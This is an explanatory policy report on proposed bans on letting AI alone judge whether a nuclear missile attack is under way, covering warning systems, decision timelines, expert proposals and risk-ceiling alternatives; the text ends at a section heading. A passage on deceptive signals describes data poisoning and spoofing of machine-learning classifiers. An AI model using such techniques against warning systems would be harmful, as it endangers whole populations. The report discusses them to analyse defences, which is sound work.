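# Proposed bans on fully automated threat characterization in nuclear warning

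## How a missile warning becomes a judgment that an attack is under way

In nuclear early warning, satellites, radars, communications links and the people who run them detect missile launches and report them to national leaders while they can still act. They form the front end of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems and people that inform nuclear decisions and transmit orders. Threat characterization is the step between the first flash on a satellite's sensor and a call to the president. It involves judging whether a detected event is an attack, as well as its origin, size, type and likely targets. US doctrine also uses the term "attack assessment."

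Computers have helped people judge whether a missile attack is under way since the Cold War, and machine learning could allow a computer to make that judgment alone. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of these pledges do not specify who or what decides that missiles are on the way. Some experts would also ban states from using AI as a sole classifier, meaning a system whose verdict on an attack reaches decision-makers without a separate human judgment of the evidence. AI could still filter and combine sensor data. The effect of such a ban would depend on who makes the judgment now, what evidence they use, and how many minutes they have.

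The United States has published more about its warning system than any other nuclear power. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the whole NC3 network, including the warning system, at more than 250 components, which the armed services added piece by piece over decades. Much of the public detail on procedure comes from a 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence. Hayes (2026), who goes through the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it but thinks the basic design still holds.

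### From a heat signature to a conference call

A ballistic missile is easiest to spot in its first few minutes, while its motor burns. Six infrared satellites in geostationary orbit scan for that heat, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). They are part of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which images the whole earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The system can use the heat signature and its movement to determine the missile's type, its speed when the motor burns out, its trajectory and its likely point of impact.

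The sensors pick up jet afterburners and wildfires as well as missiles, and Strategic Command lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise. The early work on the ground is therefore mostly ruling out signals that don't come from missiles. Crews of the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, run the satellites and the control station that turns their data into event reports. Space Operations Command's mission directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) makes the squadron responsible for analyzing, characterizing and validating warning data before it goes to the command centers.

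Once the motor burns out, the missile coasts through space and gives off far less heat. Radars then do most of the tracking. Cortino and Murphy list radar sites in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. A radar measures an object's position and speed, which allows a more reliable count and a better prediction of impact. But it can't detect the object until it rises above the radar's horizon, which can take up to ten minutes from launch for a missile coming over the Arctic.

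Software then has to work out whether a satellite report and a radar track belong to the same missile. Mistakes here change the apparent size of the attack. If the satellites and a radar give different locations for a launch, the display may show two missiles when there is only one. In the 1980s system, debris sometimes made four or five missiles look like thirty.

The reports come together at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and at the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Military and civilian staff from both countries run the center around the clock, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). Their jobs include checking whether the sensors are working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, a 1980s account, describes how the NORAD command director contacted sensor sites worldwide as soon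 as a launch appeared, then told the other command posts whether it threatened North America.

A radar's failure to detect missiles is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working and covers the right part of the sky. Hayes reports that Strategic Command therefore grades each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers: green for 75 percent or more, yellow for at least 25 percent, and red for anything less.

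After a missile is detected, a commander has to judge whether it is an attack or something else, such as a research and development launch. Everything that follows depends on that assessment, NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The assessment includes a level of confidence. Medium or high confidence is enough to alert the White House, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), and the president then joins an emergency conference with advisers.

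Officers hold lower-level conferences before one that includes the president. In the 1980s there were three levels. Duty officers called a missile display conference for any launch that might matter. If the ground sites confirmed the data, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. The third level, a missile attack conference, included the president, and no one had convened one by 1985.

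### What characterization adds to detection

Detection establishes that something has launched or exploded. Strategic Command distinguishes it from "discrimination," which separates events that threaten US interests from those that do not, and from "notification," which passes the results to command centers. A leader who receives a full characterization also learns whether the event is an attack, who launched it, how many missiles are in flight, what kind they are and where they will probably land. The US government has asked industry for new approaches to a similar list of tasks, including attack origin, weapon identification and "threat determination," in a notice that InstantMarkets reposted as *Request for Information (RFI) for FA872323R0003*.

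A warning system can correctly detect an object but mischaracterize it. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a real object in space and registered it as a submarine-launched missile, which led officers to convene a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A foreign test launch poses a milder form of the same problem, because the missile is real but isn't part of an attack. Strategic Command also treats "event mistyping" as a separate error, in which the crew reports a real missile but puts it in the wrong class. The class determines what other people do next.

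To choose a response, a leader needs to know how large the attack is. One missile cannot disarm a country that has hundreds of silos and submarines at sea, so the leader can try to intercept it, call the other capital, or wait for it to land. If several hundred warheads are heading for the missile fields, waiting may mean losing the land-based force, and the pressure to fire at once is greatest. The predicted targets also matter, because strikes on silos, cities or Washington would leave different forces intact and call for different responses.

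The number of missiles detected also affects whether a commander believes the warning. Dozens of separate tracks are hard to blame on a glitch, whereas a single ambiguous missile gives the commander little to go on. But even a single missile could be part of a major attack. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol 2022), a set of slides on Russia's warning system, pairs the 1995 alert that a scientific rocket set off in Russia with diagrams of a high-altitude nuclear explosion blinding Russian radars. One warhead could blind the radars this way ahead of a larger strike. Proposals for a ban therefore tend to cover the size of an attack as well as its existence. A classifier that correctly reports an attack but counts five missiles as thirty could still push a president toward the wrong order.

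### The minutes available

Long-range missiles fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces. To retaliate before the attack damaged its weapons or its command system, the United States would have to identify the attack, assess it, communicate, decide and launch within that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The 2024 *Defense Primer* includes the same estimate.

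This schedule comes from launch under attack, the option of launching nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. Falcone and colleagues date the US posture to 1979, when officials feared that a Soviet surprise strike could destroy the Minuteman missiles and the command posts together. Planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left 25 for satellite and radar detection, operator assessment, communication and the president's decision.

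If the president takes ten of those minutes, everyone who handles the warning before then has about fifteen. For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves ten minutes, and the president would use all of them. Some estimates from the 1980s put the flight time of such missiles at only nine to twelve minutes.

Launch under attack is an option that a president may decline. Falcone and colleagues propose replacing it with a delayed strike that the president could order and then cancel if the warning proved false. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. As long as launch under attack remains an option, however, warning has to arrive early enough for the president to use it, and each minute spent checking a report leaves less time to decide.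 Much of the appeal of automation in this field comes from this time pressure.

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of sensor

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). With a given set of sensors, changing the alert threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Strategic Command acknowledges in its 2011 instruction that this balance can be adjusted but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

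US forces balance speed against false reports differently for different users. Troops in range of short-range missiles need to take cover within minutes, so regional commanders have adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports because an unnecessary run to a shelter does little harm. Warning for the president has to meet a much stricter standard, and Strategic Command repeatedly calls for it to be "unambiguous." Hayes finds that word troubling. He argues that real information is usually degraded, and that a system built to assume clear information may mislead the people who depend on it.

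The main technical defense against false positives is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 places it at the center of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, the network that collates US warning data and assesses whether an attack is occurring. The two sources are normally infrared satellites and radar. Space Operations Command says the satellites' output cannot by itself give unambiguous strategic warning. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions can also supply the second source, as War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains, but only after a weapon has gone off.

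Requiring two sensors to agree makes false alarms less likely but raises the risk of missing a real attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has one chance in a thousand, over some period, of reporting a missile that does not exist. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But if each sensor fails to detect a real missile one time in a hundred, a rule that requires both to detect it will fail about two times in a hundred (1 − 0.99²).

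Comparing infrared and radar data helps only if errors in one are independent of errors in the other. Sunlight that fools an infrared camera does not affect a radar, but a fault in a computer that processes data from both can corrupt both at once. Their agreement is then not evidence of an attack.

### How Russia and China differ

Much less is publicly known about systems outside the United States. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War network that links hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. Postol's slides focus on the Russian network's technical shortfalls. China's system is simpler and has little old hardware to retrofit, so new technology is easier to add.

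The role of software is also most in question in China's case. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles and enable a counterstrike before the first warheads detonate. It therefore has both types of sensor that dual phenomenology needs. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, nevertheless judge that China probably does not require the two to agree. They cite Chinese military research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one track or picture. Fusion reduces the noise from any one sensor, keeps working if one fails, and saves time. But an operator who receives a single fused assessment may be unable to tell which sensors support it.

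Research papers are weak evidence of what officers do on duty, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge China's requirements with high confidence. But their point about fusion applies to any country that adopts it.

### What machines already do

In the US chain, software does most of the calculation, and people handle the steps where someone has to vouch for the result. The division of tasks below follows the descriptions by Saltini and colleagues and by Hayes.

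| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Processes sensor signals and raises an alert when they cross a preset threshold | Crews judge whether the event is a missile or noise |
| Correlation | Removes duplicate messages and matches satellite reports with radar tracks | Staff resolve conflicts and check with sensor sites |
| Prediction | Computes trajectory, impact point and time to target | Analysts verify the output |
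| Assessment | Compares tracks with intelligence databases and characterizes possible threats | NORAD's commander decides whether North America is under attack |
| Decision | Displays the situation and response options | The president decides, with advisers |

Assessment is the contested stage. Automated systems already assess threats, and the timelines are so short that human analysts verify the output without redoing the work. It is not publicly known how much machine learning is used at this stage. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that advanced AI was being integrated into NC3. Two months later, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he considered its arrival in neighboring systems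 "all but certain."

A warning system has a human in the loop if it cannot complete a step until a person acts, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The regional warning system that Hayes describes keeps a human in the loop for its data messages. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, and in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. If the software sent the same report unprompted and the operator could only cancel it, the operator would be on the loop.

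Neither phrase specifies what the person gets to see. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. He used to check each alarm against his sensor's settings and raw data. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, and his screen now shows only that a missile is coming. He is still in the loop, because he has to act before the warning goes forward, but he no longer has the information he would need to dispute it.

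The same thing could happen at the top of the chain. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have elsewhere used broader wording that also covers actions "critical to informing" such a decision, but the agreement with China covers only the decision itself. Shanahan argues that the consensus on launch authority has overshadowed a harder problem, the false confidence that AI may create in the information leaders receive. A state could keep the narrower promise and still let a classifier supply the only account of what is happening. Its president would still decide whether to launch, but the report of an attack, the country it came from and the number of missiles would all come from a machine, and no one would have examined the evidence separately.

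## The case for forbidding AI to judge an attack alone

A launch pledge doesn't cover the warning that precedes a launch decision. Since 2021, several groups of experts have proposed rules, some limited to the launch order and others extending back toward the sensors to cover all of NC3. Few single out threat characterization. The exact rule, that AI may filter and fuse sensor data but may never act as the sole classifier, is hard to find in print, so anyone assessing it has to piece it together from similar proposals.

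### What experts have proposed

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the earlier detailed treatments, Hruby and Miller (2021) examined the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces one by one for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. They recommended that nuclear-armed states declare a policy on the role of human operators, on "the prohibition or limits of AI use," or on both. They wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood, and they advised against automated retaliation, but neither proposal concerned warning. They considered adding AI to today's satellites and radars "likely stabilizing if the risks are managed."

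The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which gathered about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in Chicago that July, asked for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of the command systems in every country that has nuclear weapons. The signatories also wanted leaders to have more time for "determining the reliability of information received." This is close to characterization, since much of assessing an attack is deciding whether to believe the warning. But they did not specify whether people or machines should determine reliability, and their proposed two-person rule applies to the later decision to use force.

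A year after Chicago, more than 200 people, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. It demands that no automated system make the "final decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that a treaty prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

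The launch clause doesn't cover characterization. The treaty clause might, depending on what counts as "reckless", which the laureates did not define. A government could argue that a thoroughly tested classifier is not reckless even if it works alone. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and wanted governments to turn its principles into rules.

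Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, spoke at the same meeting. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warned against the "unconstrained introduction" of AI into nuclear operations, by which he meant command, control, communications, planning and decision-making. His concern therefore includes threat characterization but is much broader. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the association's magazine in November, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards." A ban on letting AI alone classify an attack could be one such safeguard.

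The proposals that have come closest to official US-China talks address a different danger. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out an American and a Chinese view. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and that Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use or to attack those systems autonomously.

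Both ideas would help protect a warning network from outside interference, but as Baptista and Chen report them, neither covers who interprets the network's data. Jiang does want a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy, a problem that any wider rule would face. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise finds little clarity on what states mean by human control or by a human in the loop.

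The closest wording to a ban on letting AI judge an attack alone is in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), a blog post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. Higgins argued that decision-makers should be "never solely reliant on AI for information" and should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. This covers everything a leader learns from the warning system, including the size of an attack, but it does not quite require a human to judge the evidence. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, so a state could claim to meet his condition if two algorithms agreed.

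In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, another post on the same blog, Agahi (2026) separates detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from determining whether it is a genuine threat. Agahi wants AI to support human judgment in the second task without replacing it. This adds the half missing from Higgins's post, and together the two contain most of the rule. However, Higgins wrote his post as a summer intern, and the two posts are still some way from a negotiating draft.

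Some official language already comes close to such a ban. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, as former White House official Pranay Vaddi recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A report of incoming missiles is plainly critical to informing such a decision. The State Department's first draft of an international declaration on military AI had similar wording, Shanahan notes, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Proponents of the narrower ban are in effect asking states to specify what "informing" covers.

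### A false report can decide the matter first

The argument for going beyond launch pledges starts from the pressure to fire land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Under that pressure, a report of an attack, whether from a person or a machine, leaves the president few other choices. Higgins makes this point when he warns that an AI mistake could end in disaster even if a human controls the final decision. Shanahan adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

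Governments have so far concentrated on the easier promise, which is not to let an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that states have readily disavowed the idea but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit in Washington, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), affirms more broadly that "AI must be kept under human control," but this is too general to settle anything about warning.

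This argument supports regulating warning as well as launch authority, but it does not by itself support forbidding a machine to judge an attack alone. A false report from a tired crew would put the president in the same position as one from a machine. Someone who believed that classifiers make fewer mistakes than crews could accept the argument and conclude that states should hand characterization to the best classifier they can build. Supporters of a ban also need reasons to think that a machine working alone will make errors that a person would catch.

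### Too few attacks to learn from

Machine learning systems find patterns in examples and tend to fail badly in situations unlike those examples, a weakness Hruby and Miller call brittleness. They point out that satellites have recorded the heat of many ballistic missile launches, and that engineers can fill gaps in this data for newer or less tested missiles by modeling how their rockets burn. There is much less data on hypersonic weapons, which maneuver in flight, and on failures of the warning system itself. Simulated data can help, but Hruby and Miller do not consider it a substitute for large amounts of real data.

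Data is scarcest for the last step, judging an attack. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so a classifier has no real example of one to learn from. Higgins makes the same objection and adds that AI makes mistakes even in controlled settings.

Even a long record without false alarms would only put an upper limit on a classifier's false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier has processed 3,000 harmless launches and called none of them an attack. If it had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing that record (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above roughly one in a thousand. If the system saw 500 launches a year, a rate just under that limit would mean a false report of attack about every two years. There is no record at all for missed attacks, so developers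 have to estimate that error rate from simulations, and their estimate depends on what they assume about how an enemy would strike.

Human crews, like AI systems, have no experience of nuclear attack and train on simulations, so the scarcity of data doesn't by itself make humans better judges. Their advantage, if they have one, is that they can notice when a situation is strange and hold back, whereas a brittle classifier might return a confident answer.

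Better AI may weaken the part of the argument about learning. Hruby and Miller were writing in 2021, before today's general-purpose models, and a more capable system may need far fewer examples to master a task. Its developers would still need examples to prove that it had. The proposed line between filtering and classification closely matches what developers can test. They can test a filter on real launches, wildfires and solar glare, but they have no real large attack on which to test a system's verdict that one is under way.

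The argument also suggests that a ban need not be permanent. Hruby and Miller's proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would last until the technology is "better understood and proven," and a state could set the same condition for a ban on fully automated threat characterization. Perry World House thinks militaries adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement made now would govern capabilities that will still be changing for years.

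### What a launch means

A missile's heat and trajectory don't show why someone fired it. Agahi argues that telling a threat from a harmless launch takes an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI system may lack. A commander will interpret a single missile rising from a known test range differently in a quiet week than during a war. The commander may also know that the other government announced a test, or that a lone missile makes no sense as a first strike. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning to be false in 1983, is the usual example of this kind of reasoning.

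Shanahan goes further, arguing that machines cannot replicate contextual understanding, common sense or moral judgment, but in the same article he expects AI to match or exceed people in more and more national security work. His claim about the limits of machines is hard to defend as a permanent fact, and current models already reason about politics at length. A classifier trained only on infrared and radar data lacks political context because its designers didn't provide any, and they could connect it to diplomatic reporting, intelligence and the news.

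Doing so would add risk, because every new source is another place where an error or a forgery can enter, and text about an adversary's intentions is easier to fake than a rocket plume. Hruby and Miller also warn that designers may build their own misunderstandings of an adversary into a system's rules or data. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that language models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. That assessment may no longer hold for newer models, but even a better model would be exposed to bad inputs from the sources connected to it.

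The argument from context supports only part of the proposed ban. Context helps in judging whether a launch is an attack, and perhaps who ordered it. But knowing the state of relations between two countries helps little with counting missiles or predicting where they will land, which are problems of measurement. The case for having humans judge an attack's size has to rest mainly on the lack of data, because no sensor network has ever tracked a real attack of several hundred warheads, with the accompanying debris and decoys.

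A sergeant at a ground station may have no more information about the diplomatic situation than the software has. Senior officers add that context when they confer. So this argument favors a human assessment at the command level but gives little reason to insist on one at every sensor site.

### Deceptive signals

An enemy can try to fool a warning system. Hruby and Miller describe two ways to do this when the system uses machine learning. In data poisoning, the attacker slips bad examples into the training data, so the system learns to make a mistake that may go unnoticed until it matters. In spoofing, the attacker alters the input to a finished system. Researchers have shown that a model can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to see. Because such models' reasoning is opaque, their operators may have trouble telling tampering from an ordinary error.

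An adversary could try to hide a launch or fake one. Hruby and Miller imagine a third party sending fake signals of an incoming missile attack as a diversion. Shanahan also worries about information that doesn't come from the sensors. He expects adversaries to use fabricated video of political leaders, and disinformation that language models have tailored to distort the signs analysts watch for before a war.

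Whether a human check would help depends on where the deception enters. If an attacker has altered an image in ways that affect only a model's output, a person who looks at the image will probably see what is really there. This is a direct argument for a separate human judgment, provided the person can see the image. But if the attacker has inserted a false track upstream of both the model and the operator, both receive the same false data, and the operator needs a second source that the attacker did not reach.

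Hidden launches are an even harder problem for supporters of the ban. A nuclear rival planning a strike would usually want its missiles to go unnoticed, since a false report of attack could bring retaliation on its own territory. It would therefore want the filter to discard real tracks as noise, so that they never reached the people meant to judge them. A rule against sole AI classifiers would not prevent this, because it still allows AI filtering. The threat of deception is a good reason to control what filters may discard, but a weaker reason to ban AI from classifying attacks alone.

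### Errors that travel between systems

Much of Shanahan's article concerns AI outside the warning system itself. Nuclear decisions also draw on intelligence databases, conventional sensors, planning tools and ordinary military networks, and AI is spreading through all of them. A flawed output from one system can become an input to another, with results that Shanahan calls cascading effects. He also warns that several models working together may behave in ways no one designed. Leaders may not even know that AI shaped the information they receive.

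Suppose an intelligence model mistakes a Russian exercise for the dispersal of mobile missile launchers. A sensor-fusion program, set to watch more closely when launchers disperse, lowers its alert threshold for that region and flags an ambiguous heat source that it would otherwise have ignored. A language model preparing the briefing then lists the dispersal, the lowered threshold and the heat source as separate signs of an attack. An officer who reads the briefing counts three signs, although all three are there only because of the first model's mistake.

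Requiring that officer to approve the warning would not fix the problem, because all the evidence would support the warning. The officer would need to trace each item back to a sensor or a report, and have time to do so. Human judgment can stop a chain of errors only if it draws on information from outside the chain. Dual phenomenology relies on the same kind of independence between satellites and radars.

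Shanahan's remedies are broader than a ban on AI as the sole classifier of an attack, and mostly less strict. He wants studies that trace how AI in neighboring systems could influence nuclear decisions, and teams that try to break those systems. He also wants any assessment supporting nuclear options to disclose its use of generative AI. He allows that the studies may show a need for "outright prohibitions," but he does not name sole classification as one of them, and he says the goal is "not to halt AI adoption." His argument is best read as a reason to know where AI is used throughout the system. A ban at one step, however important, would address a small part of what worries him.

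### Why filtering and fusion would stay legal

Most of the experts who want limits also want AI in early warning. Sensors produce more data than analysts can process in a crisis, and Hruby and Miller expect the gap to widen as states add satellites to track hypersonic missiles. Combining the data faster could give leaders more time, which strategists have long thought makes a crisis more stable. Higgins attaches two conditions. States should use the minutes saved to get the assessment right, and the warning system should still work if the AI fails.

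Filtering can also reduce false alarms, the danger that motivates the proposed ban. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or spot odd readings from a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so a ban that included such tools could make warning less reliable. The Northrop software also shows that filters are hard to distinguish from classifiers, since judging that an object is probably a missile is itself a kind of classification.

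People who would negotiate or advise on a ban on all AI in NC3 tend to dismiss the idea. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban "unrealistic" in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). He would have China and the United States break nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks of each, and look for red lines that both can accept. This method could produce a ban on letting AI alone classify an attack, though Sun doesn't propose one. Chris McGuire, a former US official who speaks alongside Vaddi on ChinaTalk, describes "no AI in NC3" as "profoundly wrong" because early warning could benefit so much from AI. He would draw the line at the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would leave threat characterization unregulated.

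Supporters of wider restrictions can argue that the narrow ban permits too much. If AI chooses which tracks a person sees, and fuses them so that no one can tell which sensor supports what, the person's separate judgment rests on evidence that a machine has already judged. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. The Rome Declaration's treaty clause and Kimball's warning both cover these earlier stages, as does the subject of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command systems. None of them calls for removing all AI from NC3.

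The worries about deception and spreading errors point to a stricter version of the narrow ban. AI could filter and fuse sensor data, but the system would have to keep the tracks it discards, and at least one person would need access to sensor data that no model had altered. Hruby and Miller doubted that people could make much use of such access. They wrote that an operator in the loop may find it hard to notice an error in an AI system's results or to work out independent results in the time available.

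## The case for limiting risk by testing and self-restraint instead of a ban

If an operator lacks the time or means to check an AI system's verdict, requiring the operator's approval may not make warning safer. Several experts who worry about AI in nuclear warning have concluded that states should limit the danger directly. Some would set a numerical limit, and others would rely on testing, independent review and each state's restraint over its own forces. Few of them reject human control. In a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), science advisers raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient," because AI can corrupt the information people use to decide.

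### A ceiling on the chance of an accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) makes the most precise proposal. It starts from the general goal that AI in nuclear command and control should not raise the risk of nuclear use. States would then turn this goal into a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. They would have to meet the limit for the whole system of AI, ordinary software and people, whether or not a person was in the loop.

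Saltini and Pan take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. Early US regulators told reactor operators which safety features to install without asking how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated those likelihoods, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research into the method. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by rip cord or by automatic device. A human in the loop is comparable to the rip cord because it is one way to meet the requirement.

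To find out whether a warning system met the ceiling, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with an error and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan start theirs with an AI model that hallucinates threat data, confidently reporting something that isn't there. Redundant systems may correct the data. If they don't, operators may check it against the warning system's source data. If the operators also miss the error, the false data moves up the chain of command and shapes a recommendation to strike. The risk from this starting point is the frequency of the first error multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails. The analysts repeat this for every other starting point and add up the results. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the state has to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

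Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces one false report of an attack each year. Automatic checks miss one in a hundred of these errors, operators miss one in a hundred of those that get through, and senior officers accept one in a hundred of those that reach them. The president then orders a launch in one case out of ten. The result is one launch in ten million years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷), which uses up the whole allowance. If the same operators see only a fused picture and pass on half of the errors they receive, the risk is fifty times higher. A rule that only required operators to be present would allow both arrangements.

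Changes unrelated to AI would also count toward meeting the ceiling. A state that gave up launch under attack, for example, would make the last branch of the tree much safer without changing its software.

Governments would have to define "accidental" carefully. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) separates an accidental launch, which results from a system error such as a computer glitch, from a mistaken launch, which a president authorizes after a false warning. Saltini and Pan use the word "accidental", but their event tree leads to a mistaken launch. A state that counted only accidental launches in the narrow sense could leave every threat characterization error out of its total. The ceiling also ignores missed attacks, so a system that almost never reported anything would easily meet it. No military would accept such a system, so each state would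 in practice set a second limit for missed attacks, probably in secret.

### Why the number is hard to estimate

No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident or on a false warning. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, about eighty years without such a launch rules out only annual risks above roughly one in 27. Confirming from experience alone that the annual risk is no higher than one in ten million would take about 30 million years without a launch.

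Analysts would therefore have to build the figure from its parts. Engineers can measure some of these, such as how often a backup processor catches errors that testers have planted, but other parts have almost no data. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, note how few real nuclear crises an AI system could learn from. The same shortage makes it hard to estimate how often a general or a president would believe a false report. Exercises help, but a crew that suspects an exercise may not behave as it would in a real alert. Human and organizational factors make up most of the safeguards in a warning system, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method is weak on these factors.

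Warning systems also differ from reactors in ways that make the method less reliable. Hundreds of reactors have supplied operating data, while only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their command systems differ. Unlike a valve failure caused by wear, a false track planted by an enemy can be timed for when the safeguards are weakest. Error rates from quiet years may not hold in a crisis, when officers half expect an attack.

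Saltini and Pan prefer a ceiling on risk partly because they expect AI to fail in new ways that fixed rules can't always anticipate. Unforeseen failures are also a problem for the ceiling, because the event tree leaves out any failure that nobody has imagined.

Setting the risk ceiling is a political choice. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace today's accepted risk thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. They argue that the public should deliberate on how much harm from AI is acceptable, and that governments have yet to agree on a tolerance. A ceiling of one in ten million per year is only ten times stricter than the 1986 reactor benchmark, although a launch could start a nuclear war. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the ceiling, their combined risk would be close to one in a million per year. The public could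 debate the figure, but the evidence that a state had met it would stay classified.

Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. That may be so, but it would leave states without a working limit. A government can decide not to let a machine judge an attack alone even if it can't calculate the risk.

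*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) offers a version that depends less on a single figure. Saltini would set thresholds based on the AI model's traits, its role in or near NC3, and the amount of human control and redundancy around it. An opaque vision model with no backup would be a high risk in early warning. The same model might be beneficial alongside redundant systems if its makers had largely dealt with hallucinations and hacking. Saltini's critical threshold is that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences." An AI model that classified threats alone would be unlikely to meet it, since nobody would have looked at the evidence before the model's assessment reached the president.

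### Lin's principles and national self-restraint

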